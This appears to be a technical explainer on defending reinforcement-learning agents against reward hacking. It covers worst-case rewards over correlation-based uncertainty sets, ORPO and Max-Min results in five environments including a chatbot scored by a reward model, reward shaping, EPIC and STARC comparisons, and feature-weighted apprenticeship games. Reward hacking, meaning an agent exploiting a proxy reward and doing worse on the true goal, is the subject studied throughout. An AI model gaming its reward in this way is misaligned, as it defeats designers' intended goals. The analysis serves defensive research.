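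The positive reward for fast driving on the clear route is also an artefact. The trained policy chooses that option 1.22 times as often as the operators do, but the ratio predicted for an option with such a high proxy value is 2.07. The adversary therefore treats the option as underused and raises its reward from 0.54, the shrunken proxy, to 0.73.

The size of the penalty also doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Suppose the robot follows the trained policy on one trip in a hundred and the operators' policy on the rest. It then drives fast near people on 1.39% of trips, compared with the operators' 1%. The quantities *L* − 1, *m* and √(χ² − *m*²) all shrink by a factor of 100, which cancels out of the formula, so the worst-case reward for driving fast near people is still −8.02. The worst-case return, however, rises to −0.028.

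### How large the penalties can get

The variance of a candidate under the reference policy must be 1, and each pair contributes its reference share times its squared reward. So no single pair can have a reward larger in size than

$$|R(s,a)|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}}$$

An option with a reference share of 1% can have a reward as low as about −10. The requirements on the mean and the correlation raise this limit slightly, to −8.02 in the robot example, so the adversary can hardly make the reward any lower there.

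If the operators drove fast near people once in a million trips instead of once in a hundred, the worst-case reward for doing so would be about −865 and the worst-case return about −346. The trained policy would behave as it did before, and the danger to people would be the same.

If a state's share is zero, the adversary can make its reward arbitrarily low, so a policy that visits the state even once in a billion steps has a worst-case return of minus infinity.

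Leaving such pairs free makes sense in a definition of reward hacking, which should not rule out real cases. But it is much too broad as a description of what a designer might want, because it allows those pairs to have any reward, including values no one would write down.

### Five test environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the methods in five slightly modified environments from earlier work on reward hacking. In each, the researchers know the true reward, but the agent trains only on the proxy.

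| Environment | What the agent controls | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of automated cars at a highway merge | Speed, gentle acceleration and distance to the car ahead | The same, with commute time in place of speed | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Strictness of lockdown rules in a simulated population | Fewer infections, milder rules and smooth changes | The same, plus political cost | Imitation of realistic and hand-written policies |
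| Glucose | Insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from blood glucose | Imitation of a conventional feedback controller |
| Tomato | Movements of a robot on a small grid | Tomatoes watered, plus a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | Tomatoes watered | A policy with 10% random actions |
| Chatbot | A language model's answers to prompts | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | The model before reinforcement learning |

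These proxies are wrong in different ways. The pandemic proxy leaves out a penalty, and the traffic proxy replaces one quantity with another that usually correlates with it. The tomato proxy is right everywhere except at one spot.

The next table gives the worst-case returns, in units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The middle version of ORPO differs from the original only in that Liu, Sun and Zheng trained its density-ratio estimate for longer.

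| Environment | *r* | ORPO | ORPO, longer ratio training | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | not applicable | −0.10 |

Max-Min does best in four of the five, by a very large margin in the first two. This is partly because Max-Min, unlike ORPO, trains on the quantity in the table. All the worst-case returns are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference policy.

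The true rewards are much closer together than the worst-case ones. In traffic, ORPO scored −666 and Max-Min −750, so ORPO did somewhat better even though its worst case was more than 19,000 standard deviations lower. ORPO also did better in the tomato and chatbot environments. Max-Min was slightly better in glucose and clearly better in the pandemic, where ORPO's −12.84 counts as reward hacking because it was below the reference policy's −12.01. The true reward is only one of the candidates a designer might have had in mind, so these results don't refute the worst-case figures. But the mismatch in traffic suggests that the worst-case rewards there have little to do with anything a traffic authority would want.

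### What a return of −19,600 rests on

We can check these figures using the limit on single rewards. A policy with an average of −19,600 must visit some region where the reward is at least that low. At most 1/19,600² of the reference policy's visits, or about 2.6 in a billion, can fall in that region. For the pandemic figure of −5.31 million, the share is at most about 1 in 28 trillion.

For the traffic task, Liu, Sun and Zheng estimated occupancies from batches of 40,000 samples. A batch of that size has about one chance in 10,000 of containing a single visit to a region with a share of 2.6 in a billion. If the batch contains no visits, the true share might be 2.6 in a billion, but it might easily be 1 in 20,000, in which case no reward in the region could be lower than about −141. The pandemic batches were smaller, with 3,860 samples.

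So in the environments with continuous states, the density ratios behind the very small shares come from a neural network called a discriminator, not from counting. The discriminator learns from samples of both policies to tell which policy each sample came from. If it is as accurate as possible, its output *d* at each pair equals the logarithm of the density ratio, so the program computes the ratio as e^*d*.

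Where the batch contains no samples from the reference policy, the network's output depends on how it extrapolates, and exponentiating that output magnifies any error. By the closed form, ORPO's worst-case return of −19,600 corresponds to a density ratio of about 420 million, averaged over the policy's time, or an output of about 20. If the outputs that dominate the average were 15 instead, the worst-case return would be about −1,600. Liu, Sun and Zheng describe the outputs in the pandemic environment as small, but −5.31 million requires an output of about 32 somewhere, which is a density ratio of nearly 80 trillion.

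They do improve the estimate in one respect, by training the discriminator for many more steps in each round. In the original ORPO program, its loss in traffic stayed near 1.4, the loss of a network that cannot distinguish the two policies. With more steps, the loss fell below 0.2. The extra steps raised total training time from about 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 to 37 in glucose.

A loss of 0.2 means that the network could nearly always identify which policy a sample came from. The policies may really have been that different, or the network may have memorised individual samples. A flexible network could do this in 200 passes over one batch, because no two samples from a continuous environment are exactly alike, and it would then output huge ratios even for similar policies. Testing the network on fresh samples would help to distinguish these explanations.

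Liu, Sun and Zheng also prove that the estimate converges to the true density ratio. The error shrinks like *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The theorem assumes that the ratio has an upper limit, and the error bound grows at least with the square of that limit, so the bound is useless in practice when ratios reach hundreds of millions. The theorem also bounds an average error, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each place. Places the reference policy almost never visits hardly affect this average, but they can determine nearly all of the worst-case return.

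The comparison between methods may hold despite these problems, even if the figures are unreliable. A policy with a much lower worst-case return probably spends more time in unusual places, and Max-Min seems to avoid them. In the glucose environment, the worst-case returns require nothing rarer than about 1 in 760, which is easy to measure with a batch of 100,000 samples.

### A floor for unseen pairs

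Pairs that the reference policy never visits need separate treatment, or every policy that visits one would score minus infinity. Liu, Sun and Zheng propose giving each of these pairs a floor value, *R*_min, the lowest reward that would make sense in the environment. All other pairs get *R*\*.

They could do this properly only in the tomato environment, where the grid is small enough to count visits. A policy's full worst-case return there is the figure in the table plus *R*_min times the share of time the policy spends on unseen pairs. This is −1.37 + 0.0000101 × *R*_min for Max-Min and −1.09 + 0.0000309 × *R*_min for ORPO with longer ratio training. Max-Min is more robust to the choice of floor, as they argue, because it spends the least time on unseen pairs. But it overtakes ORPO only if *R*_min is below about −13,500, and it is hard to imagine a purpose for watering tomatoes that would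 make one step that bad.

The evaluation in continuous environments left out *R*_min. It treated a pair as unseen if the discriminator's output was infinite, excluded unseen pairs from the worst-case return, and reported their frequency separately. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on unseen pairs and Max-Min spent none. With this cutoff, a policy could improve its score by moving further from the reference policy, because a pair with an enormous but finite density ratio counts in full, while a pair so unusual that its ratio overflows is excluded.

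A floor on every pair would be more natural, since a reward of −19,600 makes as little sense at a pair the reference policy visits once in a billion steps as at one it never visits. But this would add a constraint to the adversary's problem, and the simple formula for *R*\* would no longer apply.

### Changing the assumed correlation

Assuming a higher correlation makes the worst-case rewards milder, but by less than one would expect, because the part of the reward that the adversary controls has size √(1 − *r*²). This is 0.995 at a correlation of 0.1 and still 0.436 at 0.9. In the robot example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the reward for driving fast near people from −8.02 to −3.34. A proxy that correlates at 0.9 with the true reward would be very good by most standards, yet the adversary can still turn its highest value into a severe penalty wherever the reference policy seldom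 goes.

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies at one correlation and evaluated them at others. The middle column below shows the results for the policy trained at 0.3 in traffic. The last column shows what the closed form gives for the other correlations if the result at 0.3 is correct.

| *r* used in evaluation | Reported worst-case return | Return implied by the closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2,795 | −281 |
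| 0.3 | −268 | −268 |
| 0.5 | −82 | −243 |
| 0.9 | −22 | −120 |

The policy is the same in every row, so *m* and χ² should be the same too, and the worst-case return should change by a factor of a little over 2. The reported figures change by a factor of 127, so the differences between rows can't be due to *r* alone. Policies trained at 0.5 and 0.9 show similar discrepancies. Perhaps Liu, Sun and Zheng estimated the density ratio afresh for each evaluation and got very different results.

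In the tomato environment, the occupancies come from counting visits rather than from a discriminator. There are results for four policies at four correlations each. For three of the policies, a single pair of values for *m* and √(χ² − *m*²) reproduces all four results to within 0.06. The fit for the fourth is rougher but still reasonable. The formula therefore seems to work where the occupancies are reliable, which suggests that the discriminator caused the trouble in the traffic environment.

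For a fixed policy with a positive average proxy reward, the worst-case return rises with the correlation *r*. A designer who is unsure of the correlation can therefore pick a low value, and the guarantee will also hold at every higher one. But training at a low value can produce a poor policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9 in each environment except the chatbot. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference policy on the true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. At the other seven values it did worse, which is reward hacking by the definition the method was meant to guard against. To beat the reference policy, it needed a value of at least 0.7 in the pandemic and glucose environments, and one between 0.2 and 0.6 in the tomato environment.

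A designer without labels to estimate *r* from would not know which setting to use. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest starting with a moderate value, but a setting of 0.5 would have failed in three of the four environments. Their main method is to train at every setting and keep the policy with the best worst-case return. Only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference policy on the true reward, but the policy it kept in each of the four environments did, which would happen by chance about one time in 70. The worst-case return can apparently help a designer choose between policies even when it comes from a reward that nobody could hold.

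## Different reward functions that ask for the same behaviour

Some worst-case rewards that look absurd are ordinary rewards written in an unfamiliar way. An agent's behaviour depends on how the reward ranks policies, and many different reward functions produce the same ranking. Before calling a worst-case reward implausible, a reader has to separate the numbers that affect the ranking from those that don't.

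### Scaling, constants and shaping

A designer can multiply every reward by a positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without changing which policies do better than others. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. The designer gives each state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. As in the entropy adversary's final reward, these terms cancel from step to step and leave only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit assigned to a state, which every path that starts there then loses.

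Consider a corridor of three states. The agent starts in the first, and at each step it can move forward, wait or go back. The step from the second state to the third has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. Once the agent reaches the third state, it stays there. With γ at 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the end has a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (These totals leave out the factor 1 − γ, which would make them ten times smaller.)

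If the middle state has a potential of 5 and the others have 0, the first step earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second earns 1 − 5 = −4. The discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4, which is still 0.9.

Arriving at the end of the corridor is still the best thing to do, even though someone who saw only the step rewards would conclude that the designer wants the agent in the middle and punishes it for arriving. An agent that waits in the middle forever loses 0.5 at every step, or 5 in total after discounting. That is worse than the −4 for arriving, and the difference of 1 is exactly the original reward. Going back and forth to collect the 4.5 again doesn't help either, because the step back has a reward of −5, and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this point is often overstated, since single steps around a loop can carry positive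 shaping rewards even though no policy gains by looping.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies. They also proved that if a designer adds any term other than a shaping term, there is some environment and some original reward for which none of the old best policies is still best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues restate this converse in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

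For the result to hold, the potentials must be bounded, the γ in the shaping term must be the agent's own discount factor, and the task must either go on forever or end in a state with a potential of zero. Suppose the corridor's third state had a potential of −10 and the task stopped when the agent reached it. Walking to the end would earn −7.2 in total, so the agent would do better to wait at the start and earn 0. If the task continued, each later step in the third state would earn 1, which would add 8.1 after discounting and bring the total back to 0.9.

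When γ is below 1, adding a constant *c* to every reward is the special case of shaping in which every state has the potential −*c*/(1 − γ). This can change which behaviour is best if episodes can end. For example, if an episode ends when the agent reaches the end of a corridor, an extra point per step would make waiting forever worth 10 and walking to the end only 2.8.

### Why correlation misses the equivalence

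Whether a reward belongs to the set of rewards correlated with the proxy depends on its values at individual steps, so shaping can move it in or out of the set. Suppose the reference policy walks straight to the end of the corridor and stays there. It spends 10% of its discounted time on the first step, 9% on the second and 81% at the end. With those weights, the original reward and the shaped one have a correlation of −0.69. If the designer used the original as the proxy, the set of possible true rewards would exclude the shaped version at any positive *r*, even though both rank every policy the same way. If the potential in the middle were 0.5 instead of 5, the correlation would be +0.69, and a set with *r* at 0.69 would include the shaped reward.

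Shaping can also make two rewards correlate highly even though their best policies differ. Suppose one reward gives the agent 1 for arriving and another takes 1 away, and both are shaped with a potential of 50 in the middle. The two steps now earn 45 and −49 under the first reward, and 45 and −51 under the second. The shaped rewards correlate at more than 0.999, but the best policy is to walk to the end under the first and never to arrive under the second. This could matter in practice, because designers often shape proxies to give the agent hints on the way to a distant goal.

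Shaping also interferes with putting rewards on a common scale. Under the reference policy, the shaped corridor reward with a potential of 5 has a standard deviation 6.5 times that of the original. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation therefore makes the same difference between two policies 6.5 times smaller under the shaped reward than under the original.

An alternative is to correlate the returns of whole episodes. Gleave and colleagues show that this works if every episode starts in the same state, since shaping then shifts all the returns equally. With random starting states, it can fail. In a simple task where the agent moves along a line, it put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

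### Standard forms

A more reliable approach is to convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions, and only then compare. Gleave and colleagues do this with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Their standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where *S*, *S*′ and *A* are states and an action drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving *s* and adds γ times the average reward for leaving *s*′. If someone raises the potential of a state, every reward for leaving it falls by the same amount, so the average falls too and the change cancels. The last term removes constants. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two standard forms and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent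 rewards and at most 1.

The table applies this to the corridor, drawing each of the three states with equal probability. It also includes a second standard form, STARC, explained below. The original reward and its shaped version have the same numbers in each of the last two columns.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | EPIC form | STARC form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state to second | 0 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
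| Second state to third | 1 | −4 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Wait in first | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Wait in second | 0 | −0.5 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Second state back to first | 0 | −5 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| Stay in third | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

The EPIC column depends on the reward for jumping from the first state to the third, which the corridor does not allow. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward may have meaningless values on impossible transitions, because they never appear in its training data. Their version uses the environment's rules to choose the states it averages over, which keeps it closer to possible transitions, although it can still include some impossible ones.

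EPIC doesn't depend on the rules of one environment, so it can detect differences between rewards that would only appear in another. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one of them takes a penalty of 1 to avoid squares with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but watching a trained agent on the non-slippery grid would have revealed no difference.

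A small EPIC distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by training on one reward instead of the other, but only if the sampled transitions cover what the trained agents do. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where Mirage is higher than at the real goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on a random policy's, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. The correlation set has the same weakness in places the reference policy rarely visits, and standard forms don't fix it.

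*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that two rewards rank all policies identically in a fixed environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, shaping, and redistribution across next states. Redistribution moves reward between the states an action can lead to while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 are equivalent to 1 and 1.

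STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove all three. One of its standard forms is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where *V*^π(*s*) is the expected return from *s* under any fixed policy π. This is the advantage of each action over what π would do. In the table, π walks straight to the end. Its own moves get 0, and the other entries show how much the agent would lose by making that move once and then walking on. The reference policy would be a natural choice for π when reading a worst-case reward, because the numbers would then show which departures from familiar behaviour the reward favours.

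Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and that it bounds the worst possible regret from above and below. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But absolute values can be misleading in larger problems. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original.

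The entropy adversary's final reward, *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)], is easier to understand in standard form. It is a reward of zero plus shaping with the potential −*V*, so although its values may be large and vary from state to state, they are all zero in standard form.

### Displaying the simplest equivalent

Standard forms are designed for comparison and may be hard for a person to read. Jenner and Gleave instead search the shaped versions of a reward for the simplest one. Under one of their measures, a reward is simple if it is close to zero on most transitions; under the other, if it changes little from one step to the next. They represent the potential with a neural network and use gradient descent to optimise the chosen measure.

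On a 10-by-10 grid, they started with a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, then disguised it with shaping. Some versions used the distance to the goal as the potential, and another used random potentials, which made the result especially confusing. In each case, the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Which version is simplest depends on the measure. In the corridor, suppose the end's potential is fixed at zero and the measure for small rewards weights the five moves before the end equally. The STARC column is then simpler than the original reward, because the absolute values of its entries for those moves add up to 0.38, against 1 for the original. A designer would probably find the original easier to read. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several measures and showing the reader all the results.

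The method was less successful with rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, which still looked noisy on the grid after simplification. Jenner and Gleave take this as evidence that the learned rewards contain real errors, since the method had removed pure shaping in the other tests. Likewise, if an adversary's reward still looks strange after a good search over potentials, shaping probably isn't the reason.

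Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but some can be easier to learn from than others. A trained agent may therefore behave differently under the original reward than under the simple version shown.

### Removing shaping from the uncertainty set

Liu and colleagues, in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), apply the same idea to the adversary's choices. If an uncertainty set leaves room around a reward in every direction, it also contains shaped versions of that reward. They replace every reward with one representative of its class, the version that is smallest by the measure Ω\* used to define the set:

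$$\mathrm{Proj}(R)=R-F_{\Phi^*},\qquad \Phi^*\in\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\Omega^*(R-F_\Phi)$$

In the smallest example, two actions lead from one state to the same next state, so shaping can only add the same amount to both rewards. Subtracting the average from rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.2 and −0.2, which is the equivalent pair closest to zero in Euclidean distance. Doing this to every pair in a square of candidate rewards maps the square onto a line, because only the difference between the two rewards affects behaviour.

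Their main theorem states that, for every policy, the worst-case return is the same over the projected set 𝒰_core as over the original set:

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,R)=\min_{R\in\mathcal{U}_{\text{core}}}J(\pi,R)$$

The proof pairs each reward with its representative, which gives every policy the same return. The returns are exactly equal only if the potential averages zero over the starting states, which Liu and colleagues adopt as a convention.

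The convention matters because a change that preserves how one reward ranks policies can still alter the solution to a max-min problem. In the earlier example with two actions and candidate rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the robust policy plays each action half the time. If we add 0.5 to both entries of the second candidate, or multiply them by 3, the robust policy plays the first action three-quarters of the time, because either change affects when that candidate is the worst one. Comparing returns across candidates therefore requires a common zero point and scale. In their deep-learning experiments, Liu and colleagues encourage the convention with a penalty term, so it holds only approximately.

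If the projection leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, a designer who could solve the problem exactly would gain nothing from it. Liu and colleagues explain that the projection helps with the search for the worst reward. An adversary with exact estimates would not drift along shaping directions, but noisy estimates can push it that way and waste its steps. In one constructed example, a blind search for the worst reward needs about 16,000 evaluations in the original set and 20 in the projected one.

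A test of the explanation used a small grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a Euclidean budget of 5. A persistent share of the ordinary adversary's movement went in shaping directions, and training settled at a lower worst-case return than with the projection. But for a Euclidean budget, the formula of Gadot and colleagues gives the worst reward without a search. Its changes to the reward are proportional to occupancy and, under the same convention, contain no shaping. The shaping noise therefore resulted from solving the problem in small steps.

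The larger experiments have no separate adversary. Liu and colleagues trained agents with entropy or KL penalties and replaced the reward with an estimate of its projected version. Across eight tasks and both penalties, average returns rose in all 16 comparisons, by 9% to 108%, and training usually took 10 to 30 minutes longer. With a KL penalty, the average return for a simulated running robot rose from 1,583 to 3,288. Shaping doesn't change the best policy for a penalised objective either, and there was no adversary to waste steps, so the projected reward was probably just easier to learn from.

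Liu and colleagues also trained agents on altered rewards. For the first four tasks below, they added about 3 points to every reward of 0 or less during training, then tested on the unaltered reward. For the robot arm, Reacher, they moved the target before testing. The table gives returns with an entropy penalty.

| Task | No projection | Projection matched to the set | Squared-distance projection | Untrained random potential |
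|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,187 | 2,288 | 1,492 | 1,252 |
| Walker2d | −260 | −188 | −199 | −226 |
| HalfCheetah | −314 | −138 | −145 | −362 |
| Humanoid | 379 | 446 | 474 | 338 |
| Reacher | −6.05 | −5.85 | −5.94 | −6.35 |

The matched projection did best in four of the five tasks and beat the random potential in all five. The Hopper result is impressive because the agent kept most of the 3,215 points it earned without the disturbance. The Walker2d result is much less impressive because the undisturbed agents earned around 3,000 points and neither disturbed agent did anything useful.

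In the Walker2d task, Liu and colleagues also added the removed shaping back a quarter at a time, and the return fell from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260. All five rewards are equivalent in theory, so this is fairly direct evidence that the shaping affected how well the agent learned. The method also depends on a good estimate of the projection. With four sampled actions per state instead of the usual 64, the method could do worse than training without it.

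### Rewards that are still absurd in standard form

Shaping can't account for the most extreme results for the correlation set. In the traffic task, the worst-case return is −19,600 and the reference policy's return is zero. Shaping shifts both returns by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. In the delivery robot example, each trip is a single decision, so shaping could only add the same number to all four options. Fast driving near people would still be worth 8.75 less than fast driving on the clear route, and the same is true if "near people" is replaced with "on blue tiles".

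Projecting the uncertainty set does not remove absurd purposes from it either. The projected set contains an equivalent of every reward in the original, so if one candidate penalised driving on blue tiles, its representative does too. Liu and colleagues measured returns and training speed but did not test whether anyone could understand or accept the adversary's rewards. Their method also does not remove differences that come from positive scaling or from moving reward between next states.

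On a grid with four actions per square, a reward function has four numbers for each square and a potential has one. Removing the directions that come from potentials therefore also takes away only about a quarter of the adversary's freedom. Every remaining direction affects behaviour, but none has to correspond to anything a designer might want.

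## Restricting the reward to weighted features

The adversaries so far could assign almost any number to a state-action pair, whatever happens there. Designers usually know more than that about the true reward. A traffic engineer may not know how to trade commute time against hard braking, but knows that both matter and that the colour of the cars does not. The engineer can list the features that might matter, meaning named quantities that a program can measure, and leave the adversary to decide only how much each one counts. Every candidate reward then has the form

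$$R(s,a)=\sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

where φ_*j*(*s*,*a*) is the value of feature *j* and θ_*j* is its weight.

### A game over driving preferences

Syed and Schapire (2007) gave an adversary this kind of choice in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. In apprenticeship learning, a program learns a task by watching an expert instead of maximising a reward someone has written down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted sum of known features, and had looked for a policy whose average feature values matched the expert's. Such a policy earns about the same return as the expert under any weights, so a program that learns from a bad driver also drives badly.

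Syed and Schapire turned the problem into a zero-sum game, in which the apprentice picks a policy and the adversary picks the weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_j w_j\big(\bar\phi_j(\pi)-\bar\phi_j(\text{expert})\big),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Here φ̄_*j*(π) is the discounted total of feature *j* under the policy. Because no weight can be negative, the designer has to define every feature so that more of it is better ("no collision" rather than "collision"). Then a policy that scores higher than the expert on every feature is better under every reward in the set, so the apprentice can outperform the expert even if the designer doesn't know the weights.

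The apprentice can guarantee at least the expert's return. If the adversary announced its weights first, the apprentice could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first, as long as the apprentice can choose at random among policies.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. It finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight, by more where that policy did better relative to the expert. This shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice has been doing worse. At the end, the apprentice randomly picks one of the policies found and follows it.

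In the researchers' test, a simulated car drove through traffic on a three-lane highway. The features were avoiding collisions, staying on the road, and speed.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Feature matching | The game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | The same | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow, tries to hit cars and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road per second | The same | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
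| None | | | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

In the last row, the adversary minimises the apprentice's return without comparing it with anyone else's. Syed and Schapire describe the result as driving as fast as possible without risking a collision. These results are good mostly because someone had already decided that only speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions could matter, and that more of each was better.

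If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend listing it twice, once with its sign reversed. If the designer does this for every feature and adds one that is always zero, the value of the game falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert, because the adversary can now punish any departure in either direction. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes the two usual sets of weights in this field as Abbeel and Ng's unit ball, which includes negative weights, and Syed and Schapire's set of non-negative weights that add up to one. A later algorithm, which *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) reviews alongside Syed and Schapire's, keeps the non-negative weights but uses linear programming.

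The number of rounds that Syed and Schapire's method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 3 features to 300 takes about five times as many rounds. Under the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method, it would take about 500 times as many. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, proves a similar result about data. Suppose an agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions, and must collect one set of samples that works for every weighted average of a list of known rewards. The number of samples required also grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, and stops growing once the logarithm reaches the number of states.

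In this game, the worst-case reward for a fixed policy always depends on a single feature, the one on which the policy compares worst with the expert. A reward under which only speed matters, for example, is easy to read, but hardly anyone would accept it as the purpose of driving. The set includes it because no constraint on the set relates the true reward to ordinary behaviour.

### The weights that Linear Max-Min allows

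Liu, Sun and Zheng combine weighted features with the correlation assumption in a method called Linear Max-Min. As in the unstructured set, a candidate reward must have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. It must also be a weighted sum of the listed features, with no negative weights.

These conditions greatly reduce the adversary's choice. With three features, each candidate reward is a point in space whose coordinates are its three weights. The conditions on the mean and the correlation each restrict the points to a plane, and two planes normally meet in a line. The condition on the variance restricts the points to the surface of an ellipsoid, which a line crosses at most twice. The adversary therefore has at most two rewards to choose from, and the ban on negative weights may rule out one or both.

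The number of candidate rewards changes if the designer first centres the features by subtracting each one's average under the reference policy. Every weighted sum then has a mean of 0, so the condition on the mean rules nothing out. The remaining conditions describe a plane and an ellipsoid, which intersect in a closed curve of candidates. Centring is sometimes necessary. If none of the features can be negative, as with speed, a weighted sum with non-negative weights can't average 0 unless it is always 0.

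Liu, Sun and Zheng's published algorithm has no centring step, and both of their experiments with this method used three features for training. If their program met all the conditions exactly, the adversary would have at most two rewards to choose from.

### The delivery robot with two features

In the delivery robot example, human operators drive fast near people on 1% of trips and slowly near people on 9%, while the trained policy drives fast near people on 40%. The unstructured adversary assigned fast driving near people a reward of −8.02, and it would have assigned the same reward if "near people" had meant "on blue tiles".

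Now suppose the designer lists two features: speed, which is 1 for fast trips and 0 for slow ones, and clearance, which is 1 on the clear route and 0 near people. The operators' averages are 0.46 and 0.90, and we subtract these to centre the features. With *r* at 0.5, the conditions on correlation and variance become

$$0.498\,\theta_{\text{speed}}+0.072\,\theta_{\text{clear}}=0.5$$

$$0.248\,\theta_{\text{speed}}^2+0.072\,\theta_{\text{speed}}\,\theta_{\text{clear}}+0.09\,\theta_{\text{clear}}^2=1$$

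Only two pairs of weights satisfy both. One pair gives speed 0.57 and clearance 2.97, and the other gives speed 1.43 and clearance −2.97.

| Option | Unstructured worst case | Reward that values clearance | Reward that penalises clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, clear | −0.47 | 0.03 | −0.96 |
| Fast, clear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Slow, near people | −0.44 | −2.94 | 2.02 |
| Fast, near people | −8.02 | −2.37 | 3.45 |
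| Return of the trained policy | −2.83 | −0.61 | 1.60 |

The adversary picks the reward that values clearance, and the trained policy's return is −0.61. Under that reward, being near people is bad at any speed, and driving slowly near them is slightly worse than driving fast, because speed has a positive weight everywhere. A person can dispute this. For example, a warehouse manager might well object that a robot creeping past people is harmless. It would be much harder to argue for or against −8.02, which came from how rarely the operators did something.

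The sign rule removes the reward that penalises clearance, so only one candidate is left before anyone trains a policy. The designer could calculate that reward's weights from the operators' trips alone and then train the robot on it in the ordinary way. The best policy always drives fast on the clear route and earns 0.61, so it beats the operators if the remaining reward is the true one. Under the unstructured adversary, the same policy could earn as little as 0.35.

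At a lower correlation, the sign rule can exclude every candidate reward. Speed and clearance correlate at 0.24 on the operators' trips, so any sum of the two with non-negative weights correlates with speed at 0.24 or more. If a designer cautiously sets *r* to 0.2, no candidates remain.

The sign rule helps most when the operators' habits are misleading. In the crowded building, operators spend most of their time near people, while the trained policy drives fast along an empty corridor. The unstructured adversary gave that safe behaviour a reward of −8.02. With the two features but no sign rule, the adversary would give clearance a weight of −2.97, and the same behaviour would earn −2.37. With the sign rule, the weight on clearance has to be positive, and the behaviour earns 3.45.

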